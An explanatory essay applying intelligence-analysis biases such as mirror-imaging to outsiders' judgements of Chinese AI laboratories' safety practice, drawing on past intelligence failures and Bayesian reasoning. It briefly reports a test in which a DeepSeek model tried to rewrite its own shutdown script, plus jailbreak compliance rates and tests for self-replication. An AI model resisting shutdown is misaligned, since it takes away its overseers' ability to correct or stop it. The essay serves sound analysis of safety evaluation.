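# Mirror-imaging and analytic bias in judging adversaries' AI safety practice

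## What is mirror-imaging, and what is AI safety practice?

Mirror-imaging is the habit of filling gaps in one's knowledge of another actor by assuming that it thinks and acts as one's own side would. The term comes from intelligence analysis, where the other actor is usually a foreign government and the gap often concerns its weapons. It applies just as well to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments and AI companies in the United States, China and elsewhere must judge how carefully their rivals build AI systems while seeing only part of what those rivals do. Some assume that a rival worries about the same dangers and takes the same precautions as they do, while others assume that it takes hardly any precautions.

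Suppose an analyst in Washington has to assess a Chinese laboratory that has just released a powerful model and has published no safety tests. From the outside, the analyst can't tell whether the laboratory ran no tests, ran many and kept the results private, or tested for harms that the analyst would not think to ask about.

In September 2025, Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a newspaper report that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had privately assessed the risks its models posed to public safety and social stability and had not released the results. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and had no details of the assessment's scope or timing. If the report was right, an analyst who assumed that DeepSeek had run no tests because it had published none would have been wrong. Even after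 learning of the tests, the analyst would not have known whether they were any good. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relayed a count in which 813 of 857 releases by Chinese companies had no safety disclosure, but these companies could also have tested privately.

An analyst who is tempted to write that there is no evidence of something should first ask whether the evidence would be visible if the thing were true. This question comes from Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which grew out of articles Heuer wrote for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) between 1978 and 1986. A laboratory that tests in private leaves little for outsiders to see, so a lack of visible testing is weaker evidence that it does not test than it seems.

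People are bad at making that allowance. Heuer described an experiment in which researchers showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start and asked them to divide 100 imaginary breakdowns among its seven branches. Another group of mechanics got the diagram with three branches missing. They should have moved all the missing cases into "all other problems", but they moved only half of them. Non-mechanics did much worse. The task was also an easy one, with the information laid out in front of them.

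### Mirror-imaging and two related biases

Heuer described mirror-imaging as an American problem, in which the analyst assumes that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. A thought that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" is a warning sign. One of the failures behind this warning was that US intelligence did not foresee India's nuclear tests of 1998. In 1977, many US analysts also dismissed signs of a nuclear test site in South Africa because the country had no enemy on whom it could effectively use such a weapon. They needed to consider how South Africa saw its own interests. Heuer accepted that analysts sometimes have to use mirror-imaging because they cannot find out how the other side thinks, but the resulting judgement deserves little confidence.

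Mirror-imaging in AI might involve an American researcher at a company where the safety team can hold back a new model. The researcher learns that a Chinese company also has a safety team and assumes that it has the same job and authority.

Mirror-imaging can also produce a harsh verdict, which is easier to miss. "They have published no tests, so they have run none" assumes that careful laboratories abroad would publish their tests because careful laboratories at home do. Heuer warned that when foreign behaviour looks irrational, the analyst has often projected American values onto people who are following a different logic. Sarah Sun, who directs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, described such a logic in the article by Chang and Hsiao. American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. Experts quoted there said that Chinese companies keep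 quiet because a model with known risks has trouble winning over regulators and investors. Nobody has measured how strong these incentives are, but DeepSeek has disclosed more when it had a reason to. According to the news story *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper*, the company's researchers added safety details about their R1 model after comments from a journal's peer reviewers.

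Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Jack Davis, a longtime CIA analyst, manager and teacher, wrote that analysts see the information that supports their view more vividly and discount the rest, in an essay reprinted by Bruce (2016) in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. Two pieces of news about DeepSeek from late 2026 could easily be read in this way. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 40% without the provider's guardrails, and 12% with them. About a week later, the company published a 12-page policy on managing severe risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who already thinks DeepSeek careless will remember the 40% and call the policy publicity, while someone who thinks it careful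 will remember the policy and add that the guardrails worked.

The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and neglect their circumstances. People rarely make this error about themselves, which Heuer attributed mostly to information, since we know the pressures we were under and can only guess at other people's. Heuer suggested that Soviet leaders would have seen their invasion of Afghanistan as a response to threats near their border, while foreign observers would tend to attribute it to an aggressive regime. Similarly, an American AI company that releases a model early will tend to blame competition, but call a Chinese company reckless for doing the same. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China by the American developer Anthropic, did take circumstances into account. It predicted that a close race would push private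 firms in both countries to release models faster, without prudent safety measures.

A laboratory that hurries under pressure may be as dangerous as one that hurries out of indifference to safety. Knowing the reason still helps predict a laboratory's behavior, because one that is under pressure might slow down if the pressure eased.

### Why knowing about a bias does little to remove it

All three biases draw on what Heuer called a mind-set, the body of assumptions through which a person takes in new information. Everyone needs one, because there is too much information to take in without a filter. But people tend to perceive what they expect to perceive. In a classic experiment, researchers flashed playing cards on a screen, some doctored so that the spades were red and the hearts black. Subjects identified the doctored cards more slowly and less accurately than the normal ones. They improved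 once they knew that such cards existed, but never became as quick or as accurate as they were with normal cards.

Mind-sets also form quickly and change slowly. In one experiment, researchers showed people a blurred picture and gradually brought it into focus. People who started with a blurrier version needed the picture to become clearer before they could recognise it than people who started with a sharper one. They had made an early guess and interpreted each clearer image to fit it. Heuer thought intelligence analysts were in much the same position because they start work on a problem early, receive information in small pieces and face pressure to answer quickly.

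In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises that AI developers made at a 2024 summit. Someone following Chinese AI who formed an impression then could have fit almost two years of later news into it, item by item, without checking whether it still held.

Heuer compared cognitive biases to optical illusions, in which equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. Much of perception happens before conscious thought begins, so analysts can't correct it just by resolving to be objective. Davis agreed that no amount of warning keeps even veteran analysts from these errors, and thought that expertise could make matters worse, because experts have more to unlearn when something unprecedented happens. But Heuer thought that specialists on a country may be less quick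 to attribute its leaders' actions to character, because they know more about the pressures on those leaders, although some go too far and adopt the leaders' own view of events.

The experimental evidence describes tendencies in groups, and Heuer was clear that it cannot show that a given person's judgement is biased. An analyst who concludes that a Chinese laboratory is careless, or careful, may be right. The card experiment also suggests that awareness helps somewhat, but Heuer did not want to rely on it. He recommended that analysts write down their assumptions and reasoning so that other people could challenge them. His best-known tool for doing this is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which tests every explanation against the same evidence. Davis likened analysts' mind-sets to nuclear power plants, "great for ensuring production—in between meltdowns", but did not want analysts to give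 them up, because they help get reports written on time and are usually right.

### What counts as AI safety practice

AI safety practice is what a developer does, as distinct from what it says, to find, prevent and respond to harm from its AI. Much of the argument about rivals concerns two parts of the subject, alignment and loss of control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A model that rewrites its shutdown script in a test is a small, harmless example of the behaviour that worries people about loss of control. Researchers treat this risk as a field of study in its own right, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate heading for it, next to testing systems and forecasting their effects on society.

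Judging whether a laboratory "takes safety seriously" means asking about at least five things, and one organisation can do well on some and badly on others.

- The harms it worries about. China's internet regulator, in version 2.0 of its AI governance framework, warned that AI might escape human control and copy itself, and also that it might disrupt employment, education and reproduction, Chang and Hsiao reported. A developer could work hard on part of that list and ignore the rest.
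- The tests it runs, and whether they cover those harms. A company can be thorough about forbidden political content and never check whether its model resists being shut down.
- Its power to delay a release. Under DeepSeek's new policy, a model needs one approval for the company's own online service and another for release as open weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines. ChinaTechNews noted that clearing the first does not clear the second.
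- Its monitoring after release. A company can watch how people use a model on its own servers. It cannot watch the copies they have downloaded.
- Its response to incidents. Here too the release channel matters. Developers cannot patch open-weight models that are already in other people's hands, as FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of a DeepSeek model pointed out, so a trick that defeats the safeguards goes on working indefinitely.

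Outsiders tend to overlook such unevenness. Heuer found that analysts overestimate how far foreign governments follow a single coherent plan, and read inconsistency as duplicity when the cause is weak leadership or bargaining between departments. Outsiders can misread companies in the same way. If a laboratory's researchers publish warnings about loss of control while its product team rushes out a new model, the warnings may be sincere, and the researchers may have lost the argument within the company.

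Analysts also need to separate stated policy, actual practice and results, and the evidence for each can differ widely, as it does for DeepSeek. The 12-page document is policy. It shows that the company has described a power to withhold open weights, but it cannot show that anyone will use that power when a competitor is about to release a model. The unpublished risk assessment was practice, if it took place, and outsiders know almost nothing about it. Results are what other people find when they test the finished model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one comparison, which Anthropic cited, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards),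 compared with 8% for the American reference models.

That large gap is good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about the company, which may never have run such a test, may have run it and released the model anyway, or may have tried and failed to fix the problem. Anthropic cited the gap, along with the fact that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, to argue that safety practices in China are not on a par with those in American laboratories. That conclusion may still be true, but the second figure is better evidence about publishing than about testing. Anthropic also competes with these companies, so its judgement could be affected by self-interest, which Heuer kept separate from cognitive bias.

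### Two opposite errors, and what depends on them

Both errors start from a claim that evidence could support or undermine. The likeness claim is that a rival's developers understand alignment and loss of control much as Western laboratories do, and work on them to a similar degree. The recklessness claim is that they give these problems little thought and will release whatever they manage to build. Either claim could be true of one laboratory and false of another. The error is to believe one of them without checking, because it fills a gap in the evidence.

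The China Media Project (2025) cautioned that Western and Chinese ideas of safe AI diverge "in fundamental ways", so similarity is a poor assumption. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects to the opposite assumption, sometimes made by people who do not read Chinese, that nobody in China discusses the risks of AI. The essay calls this "quite silly".

Both claims can also be false. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of a dozen experts interviewed for *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), said that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect the Americans to deal with the hard problems of alignment and security, and think they can rely on that work. Such a laboratory would understand alignment well but do little about it, and an analyst choosing only between "like us" and "reckless"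 could not classify it correctly.

These beliefs matter most in deciding whether to slow AI development. People in the AI industry often told Thompson that America should slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but that it cannot do so unless China does too, and China will not. Many who made this argument first admitted that they were not experts on China. The United States may pass up a slowdown that both sides would have accepted if it wrongly assumes China would refuse, or slow down alone if it wrongly assumes China would join.

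Sharing safety research raises a similar problem. A rival would use the research if the likeness claim is right, but if the recklessness claim is right, it might ignore the research or take only the parts that improve its products. Anthropic supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts, but thinks the dialogue is most likely to succeed if the United States first secures a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly through tighter export controls on chips. A government that expected Chinese laboratories to act on the risks anyway would have less reason to wait for that lead before talking.

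Negotiators have already had to interpret an ambiguous signal of this kind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some participants complained privately after an official US–China meeting on AI in 2024. They said that the Chinese delegation was mostly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks never seriously engaged with frontier risks (those from the most capable models of the day). Beijing may have sent diplomats because it did not care about those risks, or because it normally sends diplomats to meetings with foreign governments.

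## What do past intelligence failures show?

Some past judgments about rivals can be checked against what the rivals were actually doing, because the facts later came out. India tested its nuclear bombs, American investigators searched Iraq, and Soviet officers began to describe how they had run their nuclear arsenal.

### India, 1998

India conducted nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and US intelligence agencies gave no warning. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, noted that the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, which took office that March, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) described a CIA paper of 13 April that barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent. The next day, the American ambassador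 to the United Nations stressed in New Delhi that Washington opposed testing. Indian leaders told the Americans that they were unlikely to do anything hasty and had begun a full review of security policy.

CIA director George Tenet gave David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, ten days to find out what had gone wrong. At a press conference on 2 June, Jeremiah said that intelligence officers and policymakers had expected the BJP to behave like a Western party, which might make a promise in its platform and drop it once in office. They also couldn't see why India would sacrifice economic benefits by testing. But the BJP meant to keep its promise, and Jeremiah thought it was keen to move fast because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

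India had also hidden its preparations well. In 1995, American satellites had spotted work at the test site and US pressure had persuaded India to stop, but the Indians may have learned from the episode what satellites could see. In 1998 they avoided the signs that had given them away and told only a small circle of officials. The American agencies collected far more satellite images than they had people to study, and they had one analyst regularly assigned to watching for a test. When a reporter asked how much of the surprise was American failure and how much was Indian secrecy, Jeremiah gave his impression that the two were about equal. Since the American half included thin staffing as well as the mistaken assumption, mirror-imaging explains only part of the failure.

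Jeremiah recommended that the agencies consult outside experts more systematically, especially after a big change such as the BJP's election, and bring in people skilled in analysis to argue for contrary hypotheses. His other proposals, which concerned management, were to coordinate the agencies more closely, have more people read images, and give someone the authority to direct collection.

Outsiders help only if they don't share the insiders' assumption. Best quoted a respected scholar of India who had written after the election that the BJP was unlikely to antagonise the United States "by going openly nuclear". Jeremiah also expected some CIA analysts to say that they had already looked for alternatives and still reached the same answer as in the previous ten years.

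In the Indian case, the BJP's manifesto was a good guide to what it would do, but its government's private reassurances were not. The case is therefore a reason not to dismiss a Chinese AI company's published safety policy just because such policies often come to nothing in the analyst's own country. It doesn't justify believing everything the company tells foreigners.

### Iraq, 2002

Four years later, US agencies made the opposite mistake by concluding that a government had weapons it did not have. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on the failure in 2005.

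The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces the error partly to an earlier surprise. In November 1990, the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they discovered that it had hidden a much larger programme than they had suspected. The commission did not blame analysts for starting from the reasonable assumption that Iraq was still hiding weapons. But the assumption hardened until they were demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took evidence against their view as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

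The clearest example concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. But Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement had almost no diagnosticity, which means it did little to separate one hypothesis from the other. Its likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true) was close to 1. But the tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This match was much more likely if the tubes were for rockets, so its likelihood ratio was far from 1, yet analysts effectively set it aside. After the war, investigators concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes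 for 81-millimetre rockets.

Saddam Hussein had ordered the destruction of Iraq's stockpiles in 1991, because inspectors were getting close and sanctions were ruining the economy. He then kept the matter vague so that Iran would not see how weak Iraq was. Only six or seven senior officials probably knew of the decision to halt the programmes, and Iraq's own generals were surprised to hear in December 2002 that there were no such weapons. One informant came close to the truth before the war, saying that Iraq would never admit to having none because this would be suicidal in the Middle East. But intelligence officers tended to treat such reports as disinformation, and in 12 years the agencies produced no paper on the possibility that Saddam had disarmed.

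People disagree about whether this was mirror-imaging. Jack Davis, in the essay that Bruce reprinted, classed it as mirror-imaging because American analysts did not foresee that Saddam might fear Iran's contempt more than an American attack. The WMD Commission rejected the charge that analysts had projected Western thinking onto a foreign culture, pointing out that other Arabs, apparently including Saddam's own commanders, had also believed Iraq had the weapons. The commission's argument is more convincing, and confirmation bias better describes how analysts treated the evidence. The commission also doubted that more imagination would have led analysts to the right answer, although they could at least have warned policymakers that Iraq might have disarmed.

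Bias was again only one of the causes. The agencies had very few sources in Iraq, and their main source on biological weapons, code-named Curveball, was making things up. The commission found no sign that political pressure had changed any judgement. However, according to The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'*, it had no authority to consider how policymakers used the intelligence. Davis was less sure that pressure had no effect. The drafters knew that President George W. Bush wanted the threat emphasised, and Davis thought such knowledge could sway analysts without their noticing.

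Analysts of AI could also build a theory that no evidence can disprove. To avoid this, anyone who thinks a Chinese laboratory is careless should be able to say what the lab could do to change their mind.

### Team B and the risk of overcorrection

The agencies underestimated Iraq and then overestimated it, and their estimates of Soviet forces had swung in a similar way during the Cold War. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, which the CIA published, covers the history of the Soviet estimates. Garthoff had worked on them at the agency and later worked on arms control, so he was not neutral, but the weapon counts do not depend on anyone's opinion.

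| Who made the estimate | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, December 1957 | Up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961 | 4 |
| US agencies, October 1964 | 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| Team B, December 1976 | 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| Team B, December 1976 | A mobile system for shooting down missiles | The Soviets never fielded one |

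The low estimates of the 1960s rested on an assumption that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a force no larger than America's would do. Garthoff found this puzzling because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, yet had decided to build more than 1,000 missiles. Analysts would have come closer to the truth by assuming that the Soviets would do what the Americans had done. If this was mirror-imaging, they seem to have projected an idea of what deterrence required rather than their own country's behaviour. People who compare Chinese laboratories with Western ones can make the same mistake if they judge Western practice by Western companies' published policies.

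By the mid-1970s, several hard-line members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the CIA's estimates were too complacent. They proposed giving the same secret data to a panel of more sceptical outsiders, who would write a competing estimate. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed in 1976. The panel, Team B, accused the agency's estimators of mirror-imaging. According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, Team B thought the estimators had misjudged Soviet aims by assuming that the factors and values behind American policy also drove Soviet policy.

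Team B was partly right. Its *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) argued that the Soviets had not embraced mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that peace depends on each side being able to destroy the other. Garthoff called its claim that there was no evidence of any such thinking demonstrably untrue. But the government's own estimators listed Soviet rejection of the doctrine as a point of agreement in a January 1977 estimate, also called *Soviet Strategic Objectives*. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised how the Team B exercise was run but agreed that the official estimates needed improvement.

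But Team B came close to inferring from "the Soviets do not think as we do" that they were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, which does not follow. Besides the errors in the table, it overestimated the accuracy of two Soviet missiles. It argued that the civilian economy was not holding back Soviet strategic forces, when Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending and would not raise it for nine years. It also worried that the Soviets might learn to find American submarines without using sound. Team B considered it ominous that US intelligence had found no sign of such a system, but no such threat emerged.

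Team B and others also called the growth of the Soviet missile force unprecedented. Garthoff pointed out that the Soviets had added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers in the five years from 1968, while the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. Treating the Soviet build-up as proof of an aggressive character and the American one as a sensible precaution is an example of the fundamental attribution error.

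Not everyone accepts this verdict on Team B. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and says some of the pitfalls it identified still affect American assessments. Garthoff thought Team B had little effect on the estimates. The later evidence goes against Team B's claims about the weapons.

The organisers' choice of panel probably made overcorrection more likely. The Senate committee found that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. A group whose members all expect to find too much trust will look for threats the original analysts missed and is unlikely to notice threats those analysts exaggerated. Garthoff wrote that the government had really needed a more imaginative "Team C".

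Some estimators defended leaning towards the worst case on the grounds that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defence than necessary. Garthoff replied that Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to American ones, so exaggerating a threat could help to create a real one. In the same way, an American government that exaggerated Chinese recklessness and hurried its own companies along could give Chinese companies a reason to take fewer precautions.

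### Soviet control of nuclear weapons

Judging a rival's AI safety practice is more like judging how carefully it handles other dangerous technology than like counting its bombers. The Soviet nuclear arsenal is a partial test, because the Americans had strong views about how to keep nuclear weapons safe.

One of their main safeguards was the permissive action link, which War on the Rocks describes as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. In the June 1962 memorandum *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, President John F. Kennedy decided to buy these devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one", a phrase from records at the National Security Archive.

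The Soviets had other ways of keeping control of their weapons, so an observer who looked for these locks in the Soviet arsenal of the time would have found none and might have wrongly concluded that the Soviets were careless. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explained that a separate organisation kept most warheads in its own stores and would bring them to the missiles or aircraft only on orders from the high command. Soviet bombers, unlike American ones, apparently never went on patrol with nuclear weapons on board. According to *Warsaw Pact*, the Soviet commander in Cuba during the missile crisis had no authority to use nuclear weapons or even to take the warheads out of storage, and Moscow sent two cables forbidding their use without its permission.

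The Soviets were more careful with some nuclear weapons than with others. Ships' crews had custody of their nuclear weapons at sea, and from the later 1960s missile crews had custody of armed missiles in silos. Podvig found that Soviet planners paid little attention to command procedures for most of that decade. They then designed a much more cautious system, aiming to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. In peacetime the system physically could not carry out a launch order. If a warning came in, the leaders could issue a preliminary command to switch it on, but they would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a strike.

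In the best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, a satellite system reported several American missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. If Podvig is right about the procedure, Soviet leaders would probably have waited for explosions before retaliating even if Petrov had passed the warning on as real, so the usual story that he prevented a nuclear war may be wrong.

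Blair (1993) judged in *The logic of accidental nuclear war* that the Soviets generally controlled their weapons more tightly than the Americans did, although the Soviet system was also vulnerable. Marshal Akhromeev, a senior Soviet commander, told American interviewers that neither side's system became fully reliable until the mid-1970s, according to a Pentagon document released through The Black Vault. An American in 1965 would have been wrong to assume either that the Soviets used the same safeguards as the United States or that they had none.

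There is better evidence of how the Soviets controlled their weapons than of what American analysts thought about those controls. In the clearest American error that Podvig recorded, the United States misread Soviet intentions, interpreting modernisation in the 1970s as an attempt to gain the ability to strike first. The Soviets had neither the capability nor a plan for such a strike on American strategic forces. Moscow never tried to explain its launch procedures to Washington. Washington might not have believed an explanation, since Americans were sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviets also misread NATO, and CIA analysts attributed some of these mistakes to the Soviets projecting their own doctrine and command arrangements onto it.

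The Soviet side of the story calls for some caution because Podvig drew much of it from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and officers may remember their own system favorably. Safeguards can also get worse. The Acronym Institute recorded a later CIA warning that Russian nuclear safeguards had weakened. One Russian official dismissed the warning, but a member of parliament found "a bit of truth" in it.

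A Chinese AI laboratory might likewise control some danger in a way that Western analysts do not think to look for. But the analysts would need evidence of that safeguard, because the absence of a familiar one does not show that another exists.

### Hindsight and the missing successes

All these cases look simpler now than they did at the time. Davis warned that once the outcome is known, critics overrate how well they would have done and underrate how ambiguous the information was. Jeremiah had ten analysts review the Indian evidence for about five days, and they could piece together signs of a coming test. But there had been similar activity at the site for years, and the hard part was telling what was unusual about the last few days. The WMD Commission called hindsight an occupational hazard of its own work.

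Investigators also study failures much more than successes, which makes it hard to tell how much harm mirror-imaging does. If it appeared in eight out of ten failures but also in 80 out of 100 successes, it would be no more common when analysts were wrong than when they were right. Nobody has counted how often it appears in successes. In India's case, analysts who assumed that the government would decide against testing were right for more than two decades after 1974. India came close to testing several times in that period and pulled back each time.

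Davis gave a similar example from the Middle East. In October 1973, CIA analysts thought Egypt would not attack Israel because they assumed that shrewd leaders do not start wars they expect to lose. That assumption is usually correct, but it failed in this case because Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, expected to lose power if he did not fight.

Inquiries may also tend to reach familiar conclusions. Richelson found the official explanations for missing India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar". The agencies may have failed to learn from the first surprise, or investigators may be able to find too little attention and poor coordination behind almost any surprise.

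The record of intelligence failures is also incomplete because bad surprises get more attention than good ones. Davis observed that the public makes little fuss when analysts fail to foresee something welcome, such as the collapse of the East German regime. If an analyst calls a reckless AI laboratory careful, an accident may expose the mistake, but the opposite mistake may never come to light because there may be no accident to prompt an inquiry.

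## What can open evidence reveal about a rival's safety practice?

The truth about India's bombs, Iraq's weapons and the Soviet arsenal eventually came out. An analyst judging a Chinese AI laboratory now can't wait for that, and has to rely on what the laboratory publishes, what journalists report and what outsiders find when they test its models. Any of this evidence can be accurate and still reveal little about how careful the laboratory is.

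### Bayes' rule

How far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind depends on its diagnosticity, and Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

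The prior odds are the analyst's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those after. If the evidence is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise fourfold, so an analyst who started at 50% moves to 80%. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the analyst's odds should not change. Iraq's statement that its aluminium tubes were for rockets was about equally likely whether or not it was true.

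If a laboratory has published no safety tests, that fits the claim that it is reckless, but how strongly it supports the claim also depends on how often a careful laboratory would publish none. Analysts can easily overlook this if they ask only whether the evidence fits the hypothesis they have in mind.

### How much Chinese developers publish

The count of Chinese safety disclosures mentioned earlier came from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. According to China Economic Review, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. For 31 releases, or 3.6%, SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Nine of those had a result at or before launch, so the other 22 presumably got theirs later. The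 firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no test result that the firm could match to the model.

SemiAnalysis counted releases, so a small variant of an old model weighs as much as a company's flagship. The total is about 95 models per company in less than six years, and most of them can't have been frontier models. The early ones also came out when few developers anywhere published tests for dangerous capabilities. A count of each company's strongest models since 2025 would be more useful for judging present practice, and it could give a very different percentage.

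A count also misses anything published after its closing date. In late November 2026, Concordia AI published its tests of a DeepSeek model released in August. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, added that Tencent had worked with two outside safety firms that month to test its Hy4 model before release.

Nobody seems to have counted American or European releases in the same way, so the 3.6% can't show how far Chinese companies lag behind Western ones in publishing. They probably do lag, since OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments of their main models. But Western companies also release minor versions and small models, and counting those would lower their percentage too.

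Even with a perfect count of publications, we could not tell how much testing developers did. The share of releases with a published result is the share that developers tested multiplied by the share of those tests they published. The SemiAnalysis figure of 3.6% would result if developers seriously tested 3.6% of their releases and published every result, if they tested half and published about 7% of the results, or if they tested every release and published 3.6% of the results.

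### What silence is worth

How much a developer's silence should change an analyst's estimate depends on how likely a serious tester is to stay silent. In an invented example, suppose an analyst starts with a 50% probability that a developer tests its models seriously, and that a developer that does not test never publishes a result. The developer releases a model and publishes nothing. The likelihood ratio of that silence is the probability that a serious tester would stay silent divided by 1, because a developer that does not test is always silent.

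| How often a serious tester stays silent | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of serious testing after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 0.95 | about 49% |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | about 33% |
| 10% of the time | 0.1 | about 9% |

The observation is the same in every row, but the analyst learns almost nothing from it in the first row and is nearly sure in the last that the developer does not test.

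Mirror-imaging affects which value an analyst picks from the left-hand column. An American analyst who expects careful laboratories to publish, as American ones do, picks something like the bottom row, often without noticing that there was a choice. The resulting 9% comes mostly from an assumption about how American companies behave, though it looks like a conclusion about the Chinese developer.

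The table also gives little support to someone who thinks well of the developer. In this example, silence can't raise the probability, which would stay at 50% even if serious testers never published anything. So "they probably test in private" may be a good reply to a claim that the developer is reckless, but it isn't evidence that the developer is careful.

Analysts who agree on how much weight to give the silence can also disagree about the developer because they started from different estimates. With the middle row's ratio of 0.5, an analyst who began at 80% ends at 67%, while one who began at 20% ends at 11%.

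Nobody has measured how often serious testers in China stay silent, but there are two clues. One is the incentives that Sarah Sun and others described, which reward American companies for publishing risk assessments and Chinese companies for keeping quiet. The other comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research body that released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, noted that CAICT's tests had found high risks in some models but that most of the reported results were anonymous. Outsiders can therefore see that Chinese models are tested, but usually can't tell which model did badly.

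DeepSeek also discloses little about matters other than safety. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gave it zero both for naming the public datasets it trained on and for describing how it collected data from the web. DeepSeek clearly had training data even though it did not disclose these details. A company that discloses so little would often keep its safety tests private too, although it may have separate legal or commercial reasons for hiding its data.

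These clues put Chinese developers nearer the top row than the bottom one, but some omissions are still hard to interpret. CAICT's safety benchmark once covered topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* pointed out that the benchmark's update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact. CAICT may have dropped the other tests, or it may have run them and withheld the results.

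Which row applies can also change over time. If more Chinese companies follow DeepSeek and Tencent in bringing in outside testers, and regulators and investors do not punish them for it, a company that tests seriously will have less reason to keep quiet. Silence from the remaining companies would then be stronger evidence against serious testing than it is now.

A regulator or customer can reasonably hold silence against a developer whatever the probabilities, on the separate ground that a company building dangerous technology ought to show that it is safe. But that rule is about who should bear the burden of proof, and an analyst estimating what the company does shouldn't use it.

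### DeepSeek's unpublished tests

In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had tested for frontier risks without publishing the results. This is the best-known possible case of unpublished safety testing, but it rests entirely on unnamed sources.

Later accounts of the report differ slightly. Chang and Hsiao referred to multiple sources and mentioned risks to public safety and social stability. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Quietly Tests Safeguards Against AI Self-Replication* attributed the news to one "person familiar with the matter" and said the tests focused on models' ability to copy themselves to other machines (self-replication) and to carry out cyberattacks. CoinCentral gave no findings, dates or model names either, and DeepSeek did not comment.

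The unnamed person may well have known what DeepSeek was doing, but someone close to the company could also have wanted it to look responsible, particularly when, as CoinCentral mentioned, Beijing was urging developers to take safety more seriously. A hurried check by two engineers could have produced much the same news story as a thorough programme. The story is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek did some testing than that the testing was serious.

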